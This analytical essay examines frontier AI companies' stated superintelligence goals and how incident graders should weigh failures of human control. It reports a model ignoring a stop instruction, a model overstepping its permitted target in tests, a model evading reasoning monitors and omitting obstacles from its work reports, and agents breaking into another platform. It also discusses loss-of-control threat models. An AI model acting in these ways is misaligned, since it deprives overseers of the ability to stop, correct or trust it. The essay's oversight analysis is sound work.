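# Frontier developers' stated goal of superintelligence and how to weigh failures of human control

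## What superintelligence and loss of control mean

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI, Meta and several other companies say they are building it, and some of their leaders say nobody yet knows how to control it reliably.

Suppose an operator tells a model to stop, but it carries on until the operator switches off the machine it is running on a minute later. No harm follows. The model's developer says that it is building superintelligence. The people who grade AI incidents, whether at a regulator, an insurer or the developer itself, then face the difficult question of whether the developer's stated goal should change how they grade the model's failure to stop.

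People disagree about whether a failure of human control should be graded more severely when the developer has said it aims to build superintelligence. One reasonable objection is that a grade should depend on what happened, which is the same whatever the developer has announced. But the developer means to build far stronger systems, probably by related methods, and if a present model can ignore a stop instruction, nobody should count on that instruction later. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on the meaning of words that both sides use loosely.

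### Superintelligence and AGI

The idea of superintelligence is much older than the companies pursuing it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more capable successors (it is "full" when no human takes part). Control was a concern from the start. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, on the condition, which Gizmodo quotes along with his definition, that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

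Most people now start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Under this definition, a chess program that no human can beat is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Bostrom explained why the margin matters by comparing humanity with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

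Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people usually place below superintelligence, is a system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. Because humans vary, this definition needs a more precise benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. It sets a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would have to beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. By these definitions, a system that only matched human experts at everything would fall between AGI and ASI.

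Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Read literally, this is stricter than Google DeepMind's definition on breadth, since "every way" allows no exceptions, and far looser on margin, since any lead would do. It also leaves open which humans the AI must surpass. OpenAI's late 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, refers to limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. When news came in November 2026 that an AI model had helped to prove a famous mathematical conjecture, Elon Musk called the result one more thing achieved by "super intelligence", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. His usage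 implies that superintelligence already exists, but it does not by Google DeepMind's definition, and one result in one field could not settle the matter.

An assessor who reads that a company is "building superintelligence" therefore has to write down which of these definitions the company is using. They differ enough to change how far off the goal is and how much stronger the finished system would be than present ones.

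There is also no agreed threshold for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and use a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, and they consider measuring general intelligence above the human level in practice an unsolved problem. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because present models already are. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, contains much the same forecast. It predicts that weak systems will have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will then be well outside the human range. A system could become very hard to contain because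 of its skill at hacking, for example, while still failing at routine office tasks.

### Oversight, failures of control and loss of control

Oversight is how people see what an AI system does, judge it and intervene. For a current model, this includes logs of its actions, other software that reads its written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), human reviewers, permissions that limit what it can access, and a way to halt it. Each of these can fail while the others still work.

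A controllability failure is an event in which people could not monitor, correct or stop an AI system as they intended, whether or not harm followed. The opening case was a contained controllability failure because the operator stopped the model by a second route after the intended one failed. If the model had merely given a wrong answer that the operator noticed and corrected, that would have been an ordinary error.

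The definition does not require harm because harm depends so much on circumstance. A model that ignores a stop instruction has failed in the same way whether it is summarising documents on a test machine or running with access to a hospital's network. Without a harm requirement, the definition also covers cases where a model evades its monitors and nobody finds out until much later, if at all. Any count of controllability failures will miss some of these cases.

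Some cases are borderline. For the launch of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Such overstepping is disobedience, and it becomes a controllability failure when the surrounding safeguards do not catch it. The 48% figure therefore measures how often GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped, but not how often OpenAI would have caught it.

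Loss of control is a lasting state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because copies of it are running elsewhere, or because so much depends on it that nobody dares to switch it off. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as Outlook India summarises it, loss of control becomes possible if future systems learn to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The report's experts disagree about how likely that is, but they judged that current systems did not have these abilities to the degree required.

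A controllability failure is an event that happens at a particular time, while loss of control is a condition that people cannot get out of. Even a hundred controllability failures do not amount to loss of control if the fallback works every time, but they do show how often people are relying on it.

### Misuse, and why alignment is not control

Misuse happens when a person wants something harmful and a system does what they ask, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. The model is under someone's control, but that person has a harmful aim. In a controllability failure, the system's behaviour escapes the people who are supposed to direct it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied its November models, makes the same distinction. It separates risks from "malicious misuse by human actors" from risks of "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior",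 in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Identity checks and refusals help against criminals but do nothing about a model that acts on its own account. The two categories overlap when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, and for grading purposes it helps to ask whose purpose the behaviour served.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment and control often occur together, but a system can have either without the other. An accounting program with a bug pursues the wrong result, but anyone can close it, so it is poorly aligned and well controlled. A trustee who faithfully manages your money under a trust you cannot revoke serves you well, but you have no remedy if the trustee's judgement goes wrong next year. OpenAI makes this point about its goal of superintelligence, writing that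 even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

By definition, a perfectly aligned system would seem to be controllable, because people intend to be able to stop it and it does what they intend. This is little help to an assessor, because somebody has to establish that the alignment is perfect, and the evidence for that comes from oversight. The GPT-6.2 card shows how such evidence can weaken. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of knowing when it was under test, left out known obstacles more often when it reported on its work, and was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These findings come from tests, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it does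 in ordinary use. Still, the alignment scores stayed about the same while the means of checking them got worse. Mowshowitz interprets unchanged scores under those conditions as a decline, which is plausible, though the card's figures alone cannot prove it.

Control lets people correct a mistake about alignment, so it is worth grading separately even when a developer has good reason to think its model is well behaved.

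### Likelihood, severity and what a grade is for

A risk assessment combines two estimates for each thing that could go wrong, namely how likely it is and how bad it would be. In the simplest form the assessor multiplies them:

risk = likelihood × severity

If an activity can go wrong in several separate ways, the assessor multiplies the probability of each failure by its cost and adds up the results. In an invented example, one fault has a one-in-ten chance each year of costing $10,000, for an expected cost of $1,000 a year. Another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of costing $100 million, for an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The second fault deserves ten times the attention, even though it is a thousand times rarer.

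Loss of control fits this scheme badly because there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency, and estimates of severity go as high as human extinction. MIRI's researchers expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. With a severity that large, any likelihood above zero gives an enormous result, so the calculation doesn't help the assessor decide which of this week's incidents to look at first. That is a good reason to use broad bands, such as minor, serious and critical, and to argue openly about which band an event belongs in.

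A severity grade for an event determines who must be told about it and how soon, whether work stops in the meantime, and how much effort goes into finding the cause. The assessor can base the grade on the harm the event did or the harm it could have done. Aviation investigators grade by the harm that could have occurred when two aircraft pass too close but everyone lands safely. Safety engineers call an event a precursor if it caused little or no harm but is a step on a known path to a serious accident.

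The model that ignored the stop instruction scores close to zero if it is graded on the harm it did. If it is graded on potential harm, its score depends on what it could have reached and on what later models with the same fault will be able to reach. A developer's stated goal of superintelligence is relevant only to those later models. It may be evidence of how capable they will be and how soon they will come, which affects both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

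James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He says their talk of future catastrophe makes them look indispensable and draws attention away from present harms, such as surveillance of warehouse workers and biased algorithms. On that view, an assessor who raises a grade because of a company's announcement has mistaken publicity for evidence. This is a strong objection to any grade based on the announcement alone. It has less force in the opening case, because a model did fail to follow an instruction, and asking the company to account for that is the sort of scrutiny O'Sullivan wants.

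### Where capability stands in December 2026

The people who pursue superintelligence no longer treat it as remote. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it within a day, although no human yet fully understands it. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in response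 to the proof that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and no longer intelligence, as Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Some experts now think that superintelligence may come as soon as 2027, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. But Outlook India notes that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without people, and Mowshowitz, in his early December survey *AI #197*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra cleverer than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They think that pace could last until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach could equally well reach its limits by then.

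## Recording the goal: OpenAI

Before an assessor can decide how much a stated goal should count, somebody has to write the goal down in a form that another person can check. "OpenAI is building superintelligence" is too loose for that. Companies publish charters, blog posts and speeches over many years, use one word for several things, and change their minds. Five questions bring out most of what a grader needs:

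1. What exactly does the company mean to build?
2. By when?
3. Who said so, and in what kind of document?
4. What condition does the company attach?
5. What would count as giving the goal up?

The target and the date help an assessor estimate how strong later models may be and how soon they may come. The kind of document shows how binding the goal is on the company. The condition matters because announcing a plan to build superintelligence only once the company can control it is different from announcing a plan to build it regardless. If nothing could count as abandoning the goal, it is a slogan, and the assessor would never know when to stop giving the goal weight.

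OpenAI has the longest record of any company here.

### What OpenAI means to build

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a higher bar than the common meaning of AGI now, because the system has to beat people at most work, not just match them. OpenAI said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter does not use the word "superintelligence", although The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the new mission as making machines smarter than people.

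OpenAI first used the word in its own publications five years later. "Superintelligence", a May 2023 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, counted only two occasions on which the company's official blog had used the term, both in 2023. That month, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They also imagined AI that would exceed experts in most fields and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. Google DeepMind's later definition also compares a system with an organisation, while most definitions compare it with a person.

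The three men also explained why OpenAI was building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world. They also thought that trying to stop it would be risky and would probably fail, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders keeps growing. So OpenAI had this goal by 2023.

Altman stated the goal more directly in *Reflections* in January 2025. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense, and that the company was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which he did not define. In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

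Part of the shift from AGI to superintelligence is a change of labels. In December 2024, as TIME reports, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long stretch between it and superintelligence. In another blog post two months later, he called AGI a weakly defined term and took it to mean a system that handles complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a lower bar than in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, where AGI had to outperform people at most valuable work. With the bar lowered, superintelligence replaced AGI as the goal. Without a definition of superintelligence, it is impossible to tell how much higher the new goal is than the old one.

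The emphasis then seemed to shift back. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. AGI appears twice in the text, compared with twelve times in the Charter. Superintelligence appears once, as something that a handful of companies might control if power is not spread more widely. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI now cared less about AGI and more about getting its technology to everyone. Her article also expands AGI as "artificial general superintelligence", which shows how easily the terms are confused.

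In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three current goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Superintelligence is not on the list, but a company that wanted AI to help make more capable AI would build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

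An assessor who tracked the goal by counting words would have wrongly marked it down that spring. In the November essay, OpenAI looked ahead to superintelligence by name and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Nothing the company published in between withdrew the goal.

### By when

OpenAI's leaders have given many dates for superintelligence, nearly all of them forecasts. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years, or by 2033. Two months later, Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. In September 2024, Altman said it was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035.

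OpenAI published *Ten years* (2025) on its tenth anniversary that December. In it, Altman wrote that he thought "we are almost certain to build superintelligence" in ten more years. "We" might mean humanity, but it probably means the company, because he had just been writing about OpenAI's own research plans. In February 2026 he said in India that early superintelligence may be a couple of years away.

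These dates conflict less than they seem to, because someone can consistently think superintelligence is possible by 2028 and almost certain by 2035. Each date is therefore of little use unless the assessor also records how likely the speaker thought superintelligence was by then. On this reading, the earliest date that OpenAI's leaders call possible has moved from about 2030 to about 2028.

A forecast is also different from a target that a company organises its work around. OpenAI's closest thing to a dated target is for an automated researcher, and the company has since weakened it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki were writing only that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the research by then, "in tandem" with people. The Decoder left open whether technical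 or social reasons explained the change. The softer version is weaker evidence about how soon stronger models will come, although a lab that hands a large part of its research to AI may still speed up a great deal.

### Who said it, and where

The boldest statements of the goal are in the least formal documents. Altman published "Reflections" and "The Gentle Singularity" on his personal blog, though he wrote both in the first person plural. The Charter and the 2026 principles, which OpenAI offers as guides to its own conduct, name AGI as the mission and do not list superintelligence among the things to build. Signed posts on the company's website, such as the one from May 2023, fall in between.

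The phrase "a superintelligence research company" should be recorded as the chief executive's description of OpenAI. He has a large say in where the firm's money and computing power go, so the phrase is good evidence of what the firm intends. But it comes from a personal blog post, which nobody could hold OpenAI to, so it is poor evidence of a commitment.

A post on a company's website may not state the company's position, either. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a blog for its Strategic Futures team, where Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, wrote that people are right to worry about superintelligent AI "untethered" from human control. According to a note above the post, it gives the author's views and not necessarily the organisation's, so it would be a mistake to record that line as OpenAI's position.

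### What OpenAI has said about control

Altman publicly expressed worry about control ten months before OpenAI launched. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in February 2015, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wrote that surviving it "may not be possible". He thought a machine indifferent to people could wipe them out without malice while acquiring resources for some other purpose. He added that programs often maximise their assigned score in ways their makers never foresaw.

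Altman was not yet running an AI company when he wrote the post in February 2015, so he was not advertising a product. O'Sullivan's objection that talk of catastrophe serves the companies that engage in it therefore applies less to this post. The post is still one man's opinion, written when he thought the technology was probably a long way off, and it is not evidence about present models.

The argument in OpenAI's own statements has changed little. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an early post, OpenAI wrote that more powerful models would need new alignment techniques. It also rejected the idea that safety and capability are separate subjects, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, a company learns to control strong systems partly by building them, and waiting for a solution first would mean waiting indefinitely. But without a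 limit, the same argument would justify building the next model at any level of danger, and OpenAI did not give a limit.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Leike and Sutskever announced a new research team and admitted that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, or for "preventing it from going rogue". Their reasoning starts from the usual method of training models to behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When a system is much smarter than its raters, they no longer can, and the training rewards whatever looks good to them.

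Their proposed way out was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and run it at great scale. They described three parts to the work:

- Use AI systems to help people judge tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone, and study how a model carries what it learns from supervised tasks over to unsupervised ones.
- Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
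- Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that the tests catch them.

OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. It disbanded the team the following year, but the deadline it set still falls in July 2027. Leike and Sutskever said success would mean producing evidence and arguments that convince other machine-learning and safety researchers. This test is usable because people outside the company would judge the results. But Leike and Sutskever attached no consequence to failing it. If confidence fell short, they hoped their findings would help everyone "plan appropriately".

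In OpenAI's May 2023 post on governance, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever judged the risks of systems at the time to be in line with those of other internet technologies. They warned against applying the standards meant for superintelligence to systems far below that level. This is OpenAI's own best argument against letting the goal influence how people assess a present failure. The position was reasonable for the models of that time, but it is harder to defend for models that OpenAI now describes as increasingly difficult to monitor.

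In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI called it obvious that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems before being able to "robustly align and control them", and said this still needed more technical work. It raised the possibility that the whole field might slow down as systems came close to recursive self-improvement, and suggested that leading labs agree on standards for testing control. The statement about alignment and control covers only deployment. A company can train a system, test it and use it for its own research for months before deploying it, and could lose control of it at any of those stages.

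Altman's public tone has varied with the occasion. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, he still expected the coming transformation to be "hugely positive". His optimism does not contradict the warnings, since a technology can be both very promising and very dangerous. In a September post that Fortune also covered, OpenAI reported how much of its research was now being done by AI agents and stressed that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

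On 23 September 2026 Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* has the fullest quotations. He named two ways AI progress could go very badly, the first being that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said development might move so fast that people could no longer understand what was happening or step in. He denied that companies were trapped in a race, saying they had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he told the council the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

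Reports differ on how much risk Altman would accept. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him as saying that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* quotes him as saying that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk", and that OpenAI would try to follow a "middle path" between blind optimism and doom. Taken literally, the first statement would rule out building a system that nobody knows how to control, while "too much" allows some risk. The two are compatible if he meant different kinds of risk, but a careful record would include the quoted words and mark the stricter version as a journalist's paraphrase until someone checks it against a transcript.

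### The essay of 30 November 2026

*People must remain in control of the future* is OpenAI's most considered statement on the subject so far. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributes it to Altman and Brockman. The short statement starts from the belief that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible and leave them in charge of the future. Altman and Brockman conclude from this that building AI should continue, because of what it can do for science, business, medicine and national security, and that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

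They see commercial competition as a source of progress and choice, and as protection against any one company holding too much power. In their view, countries want the strongest systems for their security, and people everywhere share an interest in superintelligence being developed responsibly. They reject a race that ends with a single winner and want companies and countries to keep competing while agreeing on common standards, for which they offer two principles.

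One of OpenAI's principles is that superintelligence should have "evolving limits", because even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond control. OpenAI gives this only one sentence, but the reasoning is probably that people can correct or stop a system only if they recognise that something needs correcting. If they cannot follow what the system is doing or why, they may not know when to use an off switch, even if it works.

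This is a change from the year before. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had suggested solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. In that plan, alignment was the only technical barrier. OpenAI now says that solving alignment might not solve the control problem, so capability itself may need a limit.

The ceiling is meant to rise as people gain confidence in safety, security and alignment methods, and as human abilities grow. Whether a person working with an AI assistant counts as a more able human is left open. If so, each better assistant would raise the ceiling for the next model, and the ceiling might never stop anyone.

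The other principle is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas critics ordinarily have to show that a system is dangerous. OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It thinks the test for the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That last claim is about existing models, and it may be the most useful one in the essay for anyone grading incidents.

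Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed because a careful company has to operate among less careful ones. OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and it says that pausing the training and testing of its strongest models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They want standards that suit different technical approaches, give outsiders few openings for misuse and apply consistently, though they accept that applying them will take some judgement. They think society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

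Near the end, OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it and have humanity lose control over its own future, and it thinks every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. This pledge goes further than the November 2025 statement because it covers building as well as deployment. It is also in tension with the May 2023 post, in which Altman and Brockman argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and might be impossible. If others would build it anyway, a refusal by OpenAI alone would not keep humanity in control, which is presumably why OpenAI wants every lab to make the commitment.

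The pledge gives little guidance on conduct. It ranks two extreme outcomes that almost anyone would rank the same way, but the choices a company actually faces are less stark. For example, a company might have to decide whether to start a training run when its monitors catch 95% of bad behaviour and a rival is three months behind. The pledge does not settle such a case, because OpenAI has not said what evidence would show that a way of building superintelligence surrenders control, or who would decide.

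As Constantin points out, the main omissions are where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, and what would happen to a lab that did not. OpenAI could fairly respond that a proposal to competitors should leave some terms open for negotiation, and that any number it chose alone would look self-serving. That defence does not extend to OpenAI's own pledge, which needed nobody else's agreement. OpenAI has also been more specific about enforcement in the past. In May 2023 it wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and it suggested tracking computing power and energy use to make this workable. It also suggested a possible cap on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. As recently as June 2026, Altman and Pachocki backed an international organisation that could help the world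 to slow development. The November essay mentions none of these ideas, though OpenAI has not necessarily dropped them.

### A condition or a narrower goal

Only one clause in OpenAI's record, in its Charter, lets an outsider judge when the company should stop. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The clause was specific about probability and timing, though it left OpenAI to judge whether a rival deserved its help and did not promise that nobody would build AGI. Altman left the clause out of the 2026 principles, and Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not say he was repealing it, and it remained in the Charter on OpenAI's website. The principles instead include an expectation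 that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

An assessor can test whether the November essay narrows the goal by looking for a system that OpenAI would have built under its 2025 statements but would now refuse to build however good the safeguards. The essay does not identify one. Every limit in it can rise as confidence grows, so no level of capability is permanently out of bounds. OpenAI has ruled out a way of building, which adds a condition without changing the goal. That could change if labs or governments agreed on a first numerical limit, because the goal would then stop at that number until somebody raised it.

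The condition still matters for grading because it concerns control. If monitorability determines whether OpenAI may pass the first threshold, a current failure to monitor one of its models is evidence about whether it meets its own test. An assessor can use that evidence without accepting any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

| Question | Charter, April 2018 | Essay of 30 November 2026 and other 2026 statements | What changed |
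|---|---|---|---|
| What does OpenAI mean to build? | AGI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Superintelligence, without a definition; AGI remains the official mission | A higher target with a vaguer description; the proposed limits have no number, so they do not yet narrow it |
| By when? | Timeline "uncertain" | No date in the essay; Altman said in February that early superintelligence may be a couple of years away | A near date is now a possibility, though not a deadline |
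| Who said so, and where? | The company, in its charter | Altman and Brockman, in an essay on the company's website | A less formal document from the two most senior executives |
| What condition does it attach? | Research to make AGI safe, with no test to pass before building | Proof of safeguards at each capability threshold, starting with monitorability | A promise of effort has become a proposed condition on going further, with no agreed threshold and no one to check |
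| What would count as giving it up? | Helping a safety-minded rival with a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years | Never building superintelligence if the price is human control | A broader pledge with no trigger; the old clause is missing from the 2026 principles but not formally withdrawn |

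## Recording the goal: Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Meta has called its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs since June 2025, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has used its goal as its company name since June 2024. The two companies have little else in common. Meta sells advertising on apps with billions of users and wants to give each of them a superintelligent assistant. SSI is a small research lab with no product, headed by Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who helped write that company's 2023 statements on superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta tried to buy SSI before setting up its own labs, and that SSI turned it down.

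The five questions from OpenAI's record have these answers for Meta and SSI:

| Question | Meta | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What does it mean to build? | "Personal superintelligence", an agent for everyone with abilities beyond human ones, by no stated margin | "A safe superintelligence", which the company does not define |
| By when? | "In the next few years", as a forecast | No company date; Sutskever's own guess is five to twenty years from late 2025 |
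| Who said so, and where? | Mark Zuckerberg, in a staff memo, a public letter and an essay | The founders, in a short statement on the company's website; Sutskever, in interviews |
| What condition does it attach? | Each model release must meet safety criteria that Meta's board approves | Safety must always stay ahead of capability, by no stated measure |
| What would count as giving it up? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

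### Meta's memo and letter

Zuckerberg founded the labs with a memo to staff on 30 June 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta would build "personal superintelligence for everyone". He also named eleven new researchers, described Meta's advantages in computing power and smart glasses, and promised research on models that would reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He did not mention safety, risk or control. Because the memo was meant to announce a reorganisation, the omission shows little about what he believed, but it does mean that the labs began without a published condition on pursuing superintelligence.

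Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in the memo either, and news reports defined it differently. Fortune described it as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) described it as systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans". A system that only does tasks as well as people is AGI by most definitions, so a reader of the second report could think that Meta was aiming only for AGI.

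A month later, in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He also wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing these risks and careful about what it made open source. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. Fortune (2025) read the letter as a warning that the technology might soon be too powerful to make openly available.

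Zuckerberg did not say what the novel concerns were. He called the rest of the decade decisive for whether superintelligence would empower individuals or replace large parts of society. People could lose control of AI under either outcome, a possibility he did not discuss in the letter.

### What Zuckerberg now says about control

He discusses it at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026. The last risk he lists is that humanity loses control of superintelligence. But he rejects the usual plan of taking enough time to align a single powerful system with human values. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single system could be good for everyone, and that whoever controlled it, whether a person, a company, a government or the AI itself, would have too much power over everyone else.

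Zuckerberg's alternative is to distribute superintelligence so widely that its users check one another. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, business and AI itself, where many agents working for different people would compete and restrain one another. He thinks the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons.

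This is a reasonable argument about people who abuse power, but a weaker one about human control of AI, because it assumes that each agent acts for its user. If a billion agents run on the same faulty model, they all share the fault and can't be relied on to catch it in each other. Zuckerberg partly answers this by wanting several frontier labs whose models have different values. That would help with faults peculiar to one lab, but less with faults from training methods that all the labs share.

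He does explain how the agents would become trustworthy. He defines alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and contrasts this with other labs imposing their own values. He argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, alignment with individuals will have been solved. He thinks that should be enough for a safe future.

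Popularity is poor evidence of alignment, though. The user of a superintelligent agent has the same difficulty judging its work as the human raters that Leike and Sutskever described at OpenAI, and she has less time. She can tell whether a recipe was good, but not whether the agent got her the best available mortgage. Meta's own history also shows that people keep using products that have let them down, since Facebook kept growing after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, recalls that Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that the consulting firm had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users.

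The passage on recursive self-improvement matters most for an assessor. Zuckerberg thinks that any lab that does not give its AI substantial computing power to improve itself will fall behind. He accepts that such an AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", but thinks this is not inherently harmful as long as people direct the significant majority of all intelligence. He therefore wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to let AI improve itself while people keep directing that majority.

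His own example shows how hard that would be. He supposes that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of power. Suppose the system runs on a tenth of the world's computing capacity and people direct the other nine tenths:

self-improving system: 0.1 × 100 = 10

everyone else: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

People would direct 90% of the hardware but only about 8% of the intelligence. The balance would return only if the improvements spread to everyone else's machines before the system used its lead. Zuckerberg sees the danger and hopes several labs will reach self-improvement at about the same time, but admits that nobody can count on the resulting systems being benevolent.

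He writes that if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour, labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately", but he does not say whether adjusting includes stopping. Elsewhere in the essay, he warns that a policy that slowed American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk, though he allows that taking more time may be safer when that lead is longer than a few months.

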